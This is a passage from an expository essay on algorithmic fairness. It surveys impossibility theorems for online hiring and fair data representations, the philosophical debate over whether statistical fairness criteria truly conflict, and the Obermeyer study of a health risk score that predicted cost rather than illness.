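A firm may have to decide about each applicant before it sees the next. If applicants arrive in random order and the firm knows how many will come, it can use PermuteThenClassify without its shuffling step. But the order is often far from random. For example, friends of current employees may hear about a job first. Dwork and Ilvento therefore consider an adversarial order, which someone could arrange to favour particular people.

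If the firm knows that 120 people will apply for 20 places, it can still be fair even if an adversary chooses the order in which they arrive. Before anyone arrives, it draws 20 positions in the queue at random, and it then hires the people who arrive in those positions. This gives everyone the same chance but ignores their qualifications.

If the firm does not know how many people will come, no fair method exists. The queue might end after 20 people, so the firm must hire all of the first 20 to be sure of filling its 20 places. In a longer queue, whoever arranges the order can put a particular person last. That person then has no chance of a job, while each of the first 20 is certain of one. This is unfair if any of the first 20 is at a distance of less than 1 from the last person.

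This theorem, like the one about quotas, is a true impossibility result because it covers every procedure the firm could use. Even a perfect metric does not help, because the firm does not know how long the queue will be. Dwork and Ilvento considered letting the firm occasionally leave places empty when few people apply, but they report that this fails when the queue could have many different lengths.

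## No representation guarantees fairness for every later use

Dwork and Ilvento show that fair procedures can become unfair once institutions combine them. An institution could try to prevent unfairness by changing the data before anyone uses them. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) hoped to do this once for all later users. An impartial party would convert everyone's records into a form that hides their group, and vendors such as lenders would build their classifiers from the converted records alone. They wrote that applying a classifier to such records would "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier", and by fairness they meant mainly demographic parity.

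Their method describes each person by their degree of membership in a few prototypes, which are typical points in the data. It chooses prototypes to balance three aims: average memberships should be the same in both groups, and memberships should preserve as much of the original record as possible and predict a chosen outcome well. In one test, Zemel and colleagues cleaned census records to hide gender while keeping them useful for predicting income, then used them to predict age. Compared with a model that used the original records, accuracy fell by less than 7%, and the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions fell by more than 97%.

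Equal average memberships guarantee parity only for vendors who score people by a weighted sum of the memberships. Suppose everyone in group 1 has a membership of 0.5 in some prototype, while half of group 2 have 0.9 and half have 0.1. The averages are equal, but a vendor who accepts everyone above 0.6 accepts half of group 2 and nobody in group 1. The Pokémon Theorem implies that some classifier can generally still distinguish the groups after a finite list of averages has been equalized. A stricter method could make the whole distribution of cleaned records the same in both groups, which would guarantee parity for every vendor as long as the population stayed the same.

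### When the population changes

Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population. Any rule that accepts some people and rejects others must accept a member of one group and reject a member of the other. If the rule makes the same decision for everyone in group 1, someone in group 2 must get the opposite decision. If it accepts some members of group 1 and rejects others, any member of group 2 gets the opposite decision to someone in group 1.

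Suppose half of a population has the accepted person's record and group, and the other half has the rejected person's. The rule then accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The only representation that avoids this makes everyone look the same, so it is useless.

Smaller changes can also break parity. The court's earlier relabeling hid people's group membership among the 120 people by labeling a random 40% of group 2's low-risk members as high-risk. Suppose the court keeps doing this, but next year group 2 contains 25 people at risk 0.8 and 35 at 0.2. About 39 of its 60 members (65%) now get the high-risk label, compared with 50% in group 1, so a rule that flags everyone with the label no longer satisfies parity.

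Lechner and Ben-David (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations*, accept that the worst case is unlikely in practice but expect any shift in the population to affect fairness. This expectation is slightly too strong, because parity compares rates within each group, so a change in the groups' relative sizes does no harm by itself. In their example, a designer's data contain 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a bank branch has 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. Fairness suffers if the branch's applicants also differ from the designer's sample in other ways, as they probably will.

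Equal error rates can be lost just as easily when the population changes. Two jobs may require the same skills but attract different applicants, and a classifier with equal error rates across groups in one pool may have very unequal rates in the other. Lechner and colleagues show that for any rule that accepts some people and rejects others, there is a population in which its error rates are unequal, unless the rule is always right or always wrong.

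### Two tasks on one population

If the population is fixed and the designer knows it, demographic parity for every user becomes possible. Equal error rates remain out of reach if the representation has to serve two different tasks perfectly. Suppose an employer wants to know who will be a good worker and a lender wants to know who will repay a loan. Each group has 12 people:

| | Good worker, repays | Good worker, defaults | Poor worker, repays | Poor worker, defaults |
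|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Group 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

If the cleaned records show both who is a good worker and who would repay a loan, the employer and the lender can each make perfect decisions, but each can also use the other's rule. An employer who hires the people who would repay a loan still has equal error rates across the groups. This employer rejects 25% of the good workers in each group (2 of 8 in group 1 and 1 of 4 in group 2) and hires 25% of the poor ones (1 of 4 and 2 of 8). A lender who lends to the good workers has unequal error rates. This lender turns away 14% of the people who would repay in group 1 (1 of 7) but 40% in group 2 (2 of 5), and lends to 40% of the defaulters in group 1 (2 of 5) but 14% in group 2 (1 of 7).

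The cleaned records could show less:

| Cleaned records show | Employer's best accuracy | Lender's best accuracy | Does every rule have equal error rates on both tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts | 100% | 100% | No |
| Repayment only | 75% | 100% | Yes |
| Quality of work only | 100% | 75% | No |

No version has all three advantages, and Lechner and colleagues prove this in general. If both users can make perfect decisions, the representation must allow both rules. For every use to be fair, the repayment rule must have equal error rates across groups when an employer uses it, and the work rule must have equal error rates when a lender uses it. The second requirement means that both groups have the same share of good workers among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. An employer who hired by the repayment rule would therefore have equal predictive values as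 well as equal error rates. As Lechner and Ben-David point out, by the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues this is possible only if prediction is perfect or both groups have the same share of good workers. Prediction is not perfect, because some good workers default or some bad ones repay, so the shares of good workers must be equal. The same argument with the tasks exchanged shows that the repayment rates must also be equal.

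The theorem therefore applies whenever at least one task has unequal base rates, unless the tasks are exact opposites. The 2021 paper overlooked this exception, and the 2022 paper states it in a footnote. If one user predicts repayment and another predicts default, a record of who will repay lets both predict perfectly, and every rule based on it has equal error rates across groups.

This result holds even when the designer knows both tasks in advance, but it applies only if the representation must allow perfect accuracy on both. In the example, recording only repayment makes every use fair and still lets the employer decide correctly about three people in four. Lechner and Ben-David leave open how much accuracy a designer must give up in general. The theorem also assumes that users may choose any decision rule. Given the full records, an employer and a lender who wanted only accurate decisions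 would make no errors in either group.

Predictive parity is even harder to guarantee, because no representation can ensure it for even one task unless base rates are equal across groups. A user can always ignore the records and accept everyone, which makes each group's predictive value equal to its base rate.

### Why successful experiments do not contradict the theorems

Many papers nevertheless report fair representations. For example, *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) reports fair predictions on new tasks. According to Lechner and colleagues, most if not all such papers let the designer see the distribution on which they later judge fairness. For demographic parity, this means knowing how records are distributed in each group, and for equal error rates, it also means knowing the true outcomes for the task.

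The age experiment follows this pattern. The task was new, but the people came from the same census data, and the measure of fairness was demographic parity, which does not depend on true outcomes. If the cleaned records have the same distribution for men and women, changing the task cannot create a gap in selection rates. The experiment therefore supports reusing a representation for several tasks on one population, but not using it on another population or expecting equal error rates.

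*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2018) describes a further weakness of experiments. Even if one learning method fails to discriminate with the cleaned data, a better method might succeed. A company that cares only about accuracy has a reason to run the test with a weak method, so that the data look safe.

### How much error parity forces

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculate a minimum cost for any representation that guarantees demographic parity. Suppose a rule flags a share q of each group. In a group with base rate p, its error rate must be at least |q − p|, because each mistake changes the number of people flagged by one. Adding the two groups' error rates gives

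error in group 1 + error in group 2 ≥ |q − p₁| + |q − p₂| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 0.2, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. A court with perfect prediction could reach this minimum among the 120 people by flagging 24 in each group, misclassifying 10% of each. With the original two kinds of record, the error rates add up to at least 0.6.

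The bound gives the groups equal weight whatever their sizes, so the overall error rate can be low even when the rate in a minority group is high. If group 2 were only 5% of the population, a predictor could flag the correct half of group 1 and also flag half of group 2. It would be wrong about 20% of group 2 but only 1% of the whole population.

Allowing approximate parity lowers the minimum but does not remove it. If selection rates may differ by 0.05, the error rates must still add up to at least 0.15. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) considers an alternative, equal accuracy across groups, which a perfect predictor always satisfies. Zhao and Gordon prove that hiding group membership can help equalize accuracy if the two groups' best decision rules are similar.

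Their bound holds for every set of features, including the raw data, because it follows from demographic parity itself. A court that applied parity to the original files would therefore face the same bound. Cleaning the data can reduce accuracy further.

### The cost of distrusting the user

In *Costs and Benefits of Fair Representation Learning*, McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019) try to measure that further cost. They consider three parties: a producer that cleans the data (such as a credit bureau), a user that makes decisions (such as a bank), and a government regulator. If the regulator trusts the bank, it can let the bank use the original records and choose the best balance of accuracy and fairness. If it does not, cleaning the data makes sense because this limits what the bank can do.

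The cost of mistrust is the amount by which cleaning worsens the best balance available to a user who does care about fairness. McNamara and colleagues score a decision rule h by

R_Y(h) − λR_S(h),

where lower is better. R_Y is the weighted error in predicting the outcome, R_S is the weighted error someone would make by guessing people's group from the decisions, and λ sets how much fairness counts. The cost is the lowest score possible with the cleaned data minus the lowest possible with the original data. It is never negative, since anyone with the original data could clean them.

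In their example, there are two equally common kinds of record. Members of group 1 make up 60% of the people with record A and 40% of those with record B. Cleaning makes the two records identical. With λ = 1 and equal weights for the two kinds of error, the best rule flags a record if its outcome rate is at least as high as group 1's share of the people with that record. If the outcome rates are 0.7 for A and 0.9 for B, the best rule flags both, so merging the records makes no difference and the cost of mistrust is zero. If the rates are 0.3 and 0.5, the best rule flags only B, which the cleaned data do not allow, and the cost of mistrust is 0.05.

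In the second case, cleaning the data reduces neither accuracy nor parity. The cost of mistrust is positive because the formula keeps rewarding a shift towards group 2 even after the selection rates are equal. Flagging only B selects 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 2, and is wrong about 40% of people. With the cleaned data, the best rule flags nobody, which is also wrong about 40% of people but treats the groups equally. A positive cost of mistrust therefore does not by itself show that cleaning has made decisions worse.

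The benefit of cleaning is easier to interpret. McNamara and colleagues give a formula for the largest gap in selection rates that any user could produce with the cleaned data. For each cleaned record, the formula takes the absolute difference between the shares of the two groups that have it, then adds up these differences and halves the total. For the original files on the 120 people, the largest gap is one third, since half of group 1 and a sixth of group 2 have the riskier record. After the court's relabeling, it is zero. The producer can calculate this figure without knowing what the user wants to predict, and a regulator can rely on it for every task, but it has to be recalculated for each new population.

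### What randomness recovers

Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, instead measure the accuracy lost through cleaning relative to the best fair rule on the original data. They prove that a randomised representation can reduce this loss to zero.

To secure demographic parity, the designer ranks each group from highest to lowest risk and cuts both rankings at the same percentages, wherever the risk changes in either group. For the 120 people, the cuts fall after the first sixth and the first half:

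| Label | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top sixth | 10 people at 0.8 | 10 people at 0.8 |
| Next third | 20 people at 0.8 | 20 people at 0.2 |
| Bottom half | 30 people at 0.2 | 30 people at 0.2 |

Among people with the same risk, a lottery decides who gets which label. Since each label is equally common in both groups, every rule that uses only the labels satisfies parity. A user who flags only the top sixth makes 36 mistakes on average, the minimum for any rule that satisfies parity on the original files.

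Lotteries can improve on definite rules because a definite rule cannot divide people with identical records. In an example from Agarwal and Deshpande, everyone in one group has the same record, so a definite rule must flag all of them or none. The only definite rules with parity flag everyone or nobody, and both are wrong about half the population. Flagging a random half of the group with identical records lets the court flag the riskier half of the other group, which reduces the error rate to 3/8.

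The method also works for equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates, taken one at a time. It is still subject to the theorems of Lechner and colleagues, because the designer has to know the population and everyone's risk for one particular task. If the task changes but the population stays the same, labels that secured parity still do, but the ranking behind them may be useless for predicting the new outcome. The lottery also has drawbacks for individuals. A person who applied twice could get different labels, and in the example a low-risk member of group 2 has a 40% chance of a label that no low-risk member of group 1 can get.

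### Approximate guarantees for unknown tasks

A representation can hide the group completely and still allow extremely unequal error rates. Suppose half of each group have the outcome, and the cleaned record is a single digit. In group 1 the digit is 1 for people with the outcome and 0 for the others, and in group 2 the digits are reversed. Half of each group have a 1, so knowing the digit doesn't help anyone guess a person's group. A user who predicts the outcome only for people with a 1 will be right about everyone in group 1 and wrong about everyone in group 2.

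This record predicts the outcome no better than chance for the population as a whole. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, prove that such extreme unfairness is impossible when a representation both hides the group well and predicts the outcome well. They measure these two properties with numbers α and β, each between 0 and 1. The first is 0 if the cleaned records are distributed identically in the two groups, and the second is 0 if the records perfectly separate people with the outcome from people without it. Each of seven measures of group unfairness, covering selection rates, error rates and calibration, is at most a constant times the larger of α and β. The constant depends on the base rates, the groups' sizes and the measure.

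The guarantee covers tasks the designer does not know about, as long as the representation predicts them well and the population does not change. When base rates differ, α and β cannot both be 0, so the guarantee can only be approximate. In experiments on tabular personal data and face images, Shen and colleagues found that predictions became fairer even on tasks not used to design the representation.

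There is no guarantee for tasks that the representation predicts badly. Shen and colleagues consider this a minor loss because nobody is likely to use inaccurate predictions. But courts have used COMPAS even though its ratings explain little of the variance in new arrests. Institutions may be least protected where predictions are weak but still influence decisions.

### Which kinds of sufficient data the theorems rule out

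Most of the negative results in earlier sections assume good information, such as known risks or a correct metric, and find a limit at a later stage. Lechner and colleagues find a limit in the representation itself, because no useful version of the data can make all later uses fair.

Data can still be sufficient for a fair user. The file showing both facts about the 24 people is separating for the employer and the lender, because it distinguishes everyone whom either needs to distinguish. It also allows perfect prediction of both outcomes, so the risks are known. The theorems show only that someone could use the same file unfairly. They also do not affect faithful records, because group criteria do not use the distances between people. However, a record may be faithful for one task and not for another, since the qualities that matter to an employer may not matter to a lender.

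The theorems show that screening data once cannot ensure fairness in every later use. Records that do not reveal a person's group in one population may reveal it in another. Even where they do not reveal it, they guarantee equal selection rates across groups but not equal error rates. Lechner and Ben-David conclude that anyone who claims that a representation is fair should state which tasks and populations the claim covers.

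## Whether the theorems reveal a conflict within fairness

The theorems about groups prove that certain statistical criteria cannot all be satisfied at once. Many scholars go further and conclude that fairness itself is unattainable. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) gives several examples, including legal scholar Sandra Mayson's claim that "Race neutrality is not attainable". *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) describes the genre of much of this work as tragedy.

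The theorems reveal a conflict within fairness only if fairness requires each of the conflicting criteria, and no theorem shows that it does. If fairness requires calibration but not balance, the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues shows only that a fair score will usually be unbalanced. Whether fairness requires all the criteria is a moral question, and philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about it.

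### Coins and rooms

Hedden looks for a predictor that is plainly fair and then checks which criteria it violates. Imagine a lottery that gives each person a coin and sends them to one of two rooms. Every coin carries a label with its exact chance of landing heads. The predictor copies this number as the person's score, and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 people at 0.6 and 10 at 0.4. If the coins land in line with their labels, the results are these:

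| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coin lands heads (base rate) | 50% | 50% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads among those predicted heads | 75% | 60% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

Hedden considers eleven criteria from the literature, and the predictor violates all of them except calibration within groups. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

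1. The predictor is perfectly fair to everyone, whichever room they are in.
2. It violates balance, equal error rates, predictive parity, demographic parity and the rest of the ten.
3. A perfectly fair predictor cannot violate a requirement of fairness.
4. Therefore none of the ten criteria is a requirement of fairness.

He uses "unfairness" to mean unfairness to individuals because of their group, and he is concerned with predictions, not with the decisions people base on them. The scores don't depend on the room, and no other method would predict better. The base rates are equal, so the disparities can't come from the difference in base rates that the theorems rely on. They arise because most of the coins in room A are far from even and all of those in room B are close to even, so the predictor makes more mistakes in room B.

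The argument assumes that the predictor has ideal information, meaning that the label gives the person's exact chance and no other fact about the person would improve the prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues assume known risks so that nobody can blame the conflict on poor estimates. Hedden uses a similar assumption to show that the predictor is not at fault for the disparities. Assuming ideal information is legitimate, because one fair case that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not always require it. But it does not settle whether the same disparities are compatible with fairness when the information is worse.

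In a variation on the example, each room has 200 people and the same mix of coins, 120 at 0.75 and 80 at 0.125. Someone then blurs the labels in room B only, putting 0.6 on 100 coins, of which 76 are really at 0.75, and 0.4 on the other 100, of which 44 are really at 0.75. Both new labels are correct averages, so the scores are still calibrated, and every figure in the table stays the same. Yet the people in room B now get worse predictions because of their room. None of the eleven criteria can distinguish this case from Hedden's. Hedden accepts that calibration may not be sufficient for fairness, and that other conditions may concern the algorithm's inner workings.

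### Whether people are like coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that Hedden's example involves an unusual kind of probability. Anyone can measure a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times, but a court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times, so it relies on what similar people did.

They think this difference matters morally. Suppose one car insurer sets a customer's price using only that customer's driving history, while another uses the accident records of people of the same age and gender. The second insurer makes the customer pay for how other people drive. Several philosophers hold that people have a right to be treated as individuals, which this practice would violate. The right is not absolute. For example, an emergency doctor should use statistics about other patients if doing so is likely to save a life.

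Viganò and colleagues conclude that a prediction based on other people's data needs a justification. Suppose such a prediction raises the chance of preventing a serious wrong from 60% to 80%. This benefit may not make the practice fair unless the harm from its mistakes also falls proportionately on different groups. That harm might be proportionate only if error rates are equal. Fairness would then require equal error rates for tools like COMPAS, even though it does not require them for coins.

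The coin example cannot rule this out, but Viganò and colleagues show only that such a requirement is possible. Hedden's second example answers part of their objection. Take any calibrated algorithm that predicts, say, loan defaults, and assign the borrowers to two rooms at random. The algorithm may have learned from other people's data, and its error rates may well differ between the rooms, but it is not unfair to anyone because of their room. If equal error rates are a requirement for racial groups, the reason must therefore involve more than the source of the data.

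Hedden himself mentions differences that could supply a reason. Race has been a basis for oppression and affects people's features, and neither is true of the rooms. He thinks these differences are irrelevant to his argument because a true requirement would hold in every case. Viganò and colleagues cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who warns against assuming that a factor that matters morally in some cases must matter in all of them. If Kagan is right, unequal error rates could be unfair between races even if they are harmless between rooms. Hedden's argument defeats the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but not the narrower claim that fairness requires them between races.

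Unlike a coin's chance of heads, a defendant's risk depends on which features the court records, and calibration does not determine which features the court should use. Hedden sets this controversy aside, but it arises again in a footnote. Suppose the coins have no labels, and we know only that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 0.3 chance. A calibrated predictor must then score people by their room. If fairness also forbids using the room, its requirements conflict after all. Hedden would rather give up the ban than calibration, but where possible he would prefer to collect more information so that a predictor can satisfy both.

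### Why one standard produces unequal errors

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes disparities in real medical data like those between the rooms. It uses age, body mass index and race to estimate the risk of diabetes for about 15,000 American adults. In the data, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have the disease. If doctors follow a proposed guideline and screen everyone whose estimated risk is at least 1.5%, they will screen 81% of the Asian Americans and 69% of the white Americans. Among people without diabetes, they will screen 79% of the Asian Americans and 67% of the white Americans, so the false positive rates differ by 12 percentage points even though the same threshold applies to everyone.

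Doctors could screen 75% of each group by raising the cutoff to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans. This would harm members of both groups, because some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would miss a useful test and some white Americans at low risk would take a test that is not worth the trouble.

Economists call the underlying problem inframarginality. A cutoff sets the standard for people at the margin, whose risk is just above or below it. An error rate also counts people far from the margin, so it depends on how risk is distributed within a group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* proves that, for almost every set of risk distributions, no policy that maximises total benefit satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates. ("Almost every" here means that the exceptions have probability zero if one draws the distributions at random from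 any smooth range of possibilities.) The paper argues that unequal error rates therefore reveal more about the groups' risks than about the quality of the decisions.

Screening is an especially favourable case for this argument, because patients benefit when the doctor's decision is right, and there are enough tests for everyone. Defendants do not benefit from detention, however accurate the court's estimate of their risk. A single cutoff may be best for public safety while most wrongful detentions fall on one group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* recommends weighing such consequences directly instead of imposing a formal criterion. This recommendation counts against a 2019 Idaho bill that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates, but never passed.

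Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues more directly that equality of false positive rates does not measure fairness. In one of his cases, the false positive rate for grades is 10% in one section of a course and 40% in another. If both sections use the same grading standard, a student has no reason to prefer the first, because the same work would get the same grade in either. Similarly, among the 120 people, someone at risk 0.2 would not be flagged in either group, although the false positive rate is 20% in group 1 and 5% in group 2.

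Long also argues that the criterion leads to implausible recommendations. To equalize the rates, the teacher would have to grade the same work by different standards, or make extra mistakes in the section that had fewer. He thinks calibration matters more because it affects the threshold people face. If a score of seven means a lower risk for women than for men, a court that detains everyone who scores seven or higher is stricter with women.

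### Unequal errors as evidence

A criterion can be relevant to fairness without being a requirement of it. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that unequal errors give us reason to suspect unfairness but do not make an algorithm unfair.

Hellman starts from the difference between deciding what to believe and deciding what to do. In one of her examples, a doctor learns that a bat was in a house with a baby. The doctor believes the baby almost certainly does not have rabies, but recommends rabies shots anyway because the disease is fatal without early treatment. In another, a juror who is 75% sure that one man punched another should vote to acquit him in a criminal trial but to hold him liable in a civil one. The evidence is the same, but a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful finding of liability. Predictive parity helps a judge decide how much to believe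 a score. Since fairness usually concerns how people are treated, Hellman thinks error rates are more relevant to it.

Hellman's preferred measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In ProPublica's data, this ratio is 1.6 for black defendants and 0.49 for white defendants. It looks as if someone considered wrongful detention a minor harm for black defendants and a serious one for white defendants. Hellman accepts that this can be misleading, because the ratio also depends on who is being assessed. It would change if the police began arresting people at random, even if the courts kept the same standard. Hedden's predictor also has unequal ratios, 3 in room A and 1 in room B.

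Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to investigate, especially when one group has suffered past mistreatment. An institution that finds them should spend more on checking its data and ask whether it is compounding an earlier injustice, which can happen even if the data are accurate. Suppose prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that counts the abuse against them may predict correctly, but it uses a wrong done to them as grounds for harming them further.

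Hedden agrees that violating one of the ten criteria can be evidence of unfairness, but says the strength of that evidence depends on what we assume about the population. The evidence may often be weak, because a symptom supports a diagnosis only if it is more common in people with the disease than in people without it, and unequal error rates are normal for rules that apply one cutoff to everyone. Hellman's advice does not depend entirely on the strength of this evidence. If mistakes in the data would mostly harm one group, that alone is a reason to check the data more carefully.

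Whose harms count also matters. Hellman compares only the people whom the algorithm scores. Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, would count everyone in a racial group whom the policy affects, including crime victims, who are often of the same race as the offender. By that standard, a tool that wrongly flags more black defendants could still benefit black residents overall. Hellman considers her narrower comparison the morally relevant one, because benefiting other members of a group does not address a scored person's complaint about unequal treatment.

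### Whether fairness requires calibration

Hedden's predictor satisfies calibration, but this does not show that fairness requires it. He argues separately that a miscalibrated score would be evidence of a different probability in each group, and that this seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He says only that calibration is "perhaps" a requirement.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that in ordinary settings such as hiring, we do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. Suppose a test correctly identifies 80% of suitable applicants and 80% of unsuitable ones in each group. If half of the applicants in group 1 are suitable, 80% of those who pass will be suitable. If only 30% of the applicants in group 2 are suitable, 63% of those who pass will be. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of suitability in group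 2, but few people would call an employer biased for treating every pass alike. To correct for the difference, the employer would have to count group 2's lower rate of suitability against individual applicants from that group.

This example is the reverse of Hedden's, with equal error rates but no calibration. If the employer is perfectly fair, Hedden's method implies that calibration is not a requirement of fairness either. His defenders could reply that the employer is unfair to group 1, because applicants from that group who pass are better prospects but gain nothing from it. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* limits its challenge to cases like this one, where calibration fails because base rates differ. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that a lack of calibration is unfair in some uses of a prediction but not in others.

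Hellman gives an example in which a test is less accurate for one group. A professor sets an exam that is 75% multiple choice, and this format measures women's knowledge more reliably than men's. Whether this is unfair to men depends on whether the errors raise or lower their grades. If the errors raise the grades of weaker men, a well-prepared man cannot stand out from those men. But if the reader of the grades does not know anyone's sex, a well-prepared woman cannot stand out from them either. Both may have a complaint about the exam's quality, but neither has one about sex discrimination.

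Perhaps fairness requires something weaker than calibration. The philosopher Benjamin Eva has proposed base rate tracking, which requires only that the difference between two groups' average scores equal the difference between their base rates, so that the scores don't exaggerate or understate how much the groups differ. A score that adds 0.1 to the true risk of each of the 120 people meets this condition without being calibrated.

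Stewart, Eva and two co-authors proved that weakening calibration to base rate tracking does not remove the conflict. The two-line argument needs only base rate tracking, so when base rates differ, a balanced score that tracks them must still predict perfectly.

Nielsen and Stewart have since found a weaker condition, called Spanning, that does not have this problem. Every calibrated score satisfies it, and it is compatible with equal error rates in nontrivial cases. They say it also retains some interesting properties of calibration that other weakenings lose. The conflict therefore depends on whether fairness requires full calibration or only a weaker condition such as Spanning. Anyone who accepts Hedden's reason for calibration will still want a given score to mean the same thing in every group, and for them the conflict with equal error rates remains.

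### The same risk or the same conduct

Some people think the criteria express separate claims of fairness, and that a court must make a value judgement to choose between them. Kleinberg and colleagues present their theorem as a framework for thinking about such trade-offs. Supporters of this view can argue that each policy open to the court leaves someone with a reasonable complaint. If the court flags everyone at 0.8, it flags people who would not reoffend four times as often in group 1 as in group 2. If it uses the earlier lottery to equalise the error rates, it flags some people at 0.2 in group 2 while sparing half of those at 0.8 in group 1. The people flagged at 0.2 can object that the court spared others who were more dangerous.

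Hedden and Long would say that only the second complaint is about fairness. On their view, the wrongly flagged people in group 1 are unlucky, because the court treated them the same as everyone else with their record. Long's point about the two sections depends on keeping a person's record fixed while changing their group. If we keep their conduct fixed instead, the groups are no longer equivalent, because someone who knew only that they would not reoffend would much rather be in group 2.

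Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, state a principle that makes this disagreement precise. Under this principle, a decision rule is fair only if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race or similar traits. If future reoffending justifies detention, the principle requires that everyone who will not reoffend have the same chance of release, which supports equal false positive rates. If the risk of reoffending justifies detention, the principle requires the same treatment for people at the same risk, which a single cutoff provides.

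If risk justifies detention, the court may detain people who would have done nothing wrong, but if actual conduct justifies it, the court has to promise equal prospects to people it cannot identify. Perfect prediction would end the dispute, since everyone with the same risk would behave the same way. The disagreement therefore arises only because the court's information is imperfect, as it can be even when the court knows each person's risk, which the theorem assumes.

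Some of the conflict may also come from applying every criterion to the same thing. *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness* separates bias in predictions from injustice in the distribution of goods, and argues that they need different solutions. If fairness requires calibrated predictions and decisions with equal error rates across groups, a court can often meet both requirements by using a different cutoff or lottery for each group. But people with the same risk would then not all have the same chance of release, so the conflict is then between two standards for decisions. Hedden's argument does not settle this conflict, because it is about predictions.

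### Changing the decision or its background

The theorems take a population, an outcome and a type of decision as given. Critics of the usual approach to algorithmic fairness argue that the impossibility looks inescapable only because researchers study each decision procedure in isolation. They think reformers should work on the social conditions that make groups differ and the harm the decision does.

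A court could replace detention with hearing reminders, transport or drug treatment. The false positive rates might remain just as unequal, but a mistake would mean an unnecessary text message instead of weeks in jail. Better housing or schooling might also make the base rates equal. Equal base rates would make it possible to satisfy calibration and balance at once, but Hedden's rooms show that they would not guarantee equal error rates. The groups would generally also need a similar spread of risks for a single cutoff to produce equal error rates.

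Hedden gives similar practical advice, although he denies there is a conflict within fairness. He compares a predictive algorithm to a congestion charge that reduces traffic but costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. A city need not abandon the charge or exempt poorer drivers if it can cut their income tax instead. Similarly, a government could leave a fair predictor unchanged and reform the criminal justice system, pay reparations or change how courts use the scores.

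Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks the debate about making algorithms fair focuses on the wrong thing, because an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear connection with what happens to people. He would assess a system's harms in the context of the organisation that uses it and the political setting. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, since they treat bias as a departure from maximising profit. A lender that applies the most profitable cutoff to everyone is unbiased by such a definition, even if its loans make racial inequality worse. Kasy would study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups.

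Those who design or choose an algorithm often cannot change the background. A company that sells risk scores to police departments cannot reform the tax system, and a local government may be unable to change national law. Hedden accepts that there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon an algorithm that is itself fair when nobody can prevent the harm in another way. A designer in that position may have to weigh unequal errors even if fairness in prediction does not require equal ones.

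## When the data are not sufficient

Calibration, equal error rates and the assumption of known risk all depend on the recorded outcome. They can all hold even if the record is wrong or measures something other than what the institution cares about.

### A health score that predicted cost

Many American health systems use commercial risk scores to decide which patients should get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one widely used score with the later health and costs of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients. Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the paper, had also helped to prove the theorem about calibration and balance.

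The extra help was for people with complex health needs, but the score predicted how much each patient would cost. It predicted cost about equally well for black and white patients. At the median score, black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. The score was a much worse guide to illness. At the 97th percentile, above which patients qualified automatically, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The score did not use race. The gap arose because black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so more accurate predictions of cost would not have closed it. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the lower cost to barriers such as poverty, distrust and discrimination.

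To estimate the effect on who got help, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The black share of those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No working tool could make these exact replacements, because they depend on how many conditions each patient turned out to have. A more realistic test trained three new models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the patients above the 97th percentile:

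| Outcome predicted | Black share of those patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

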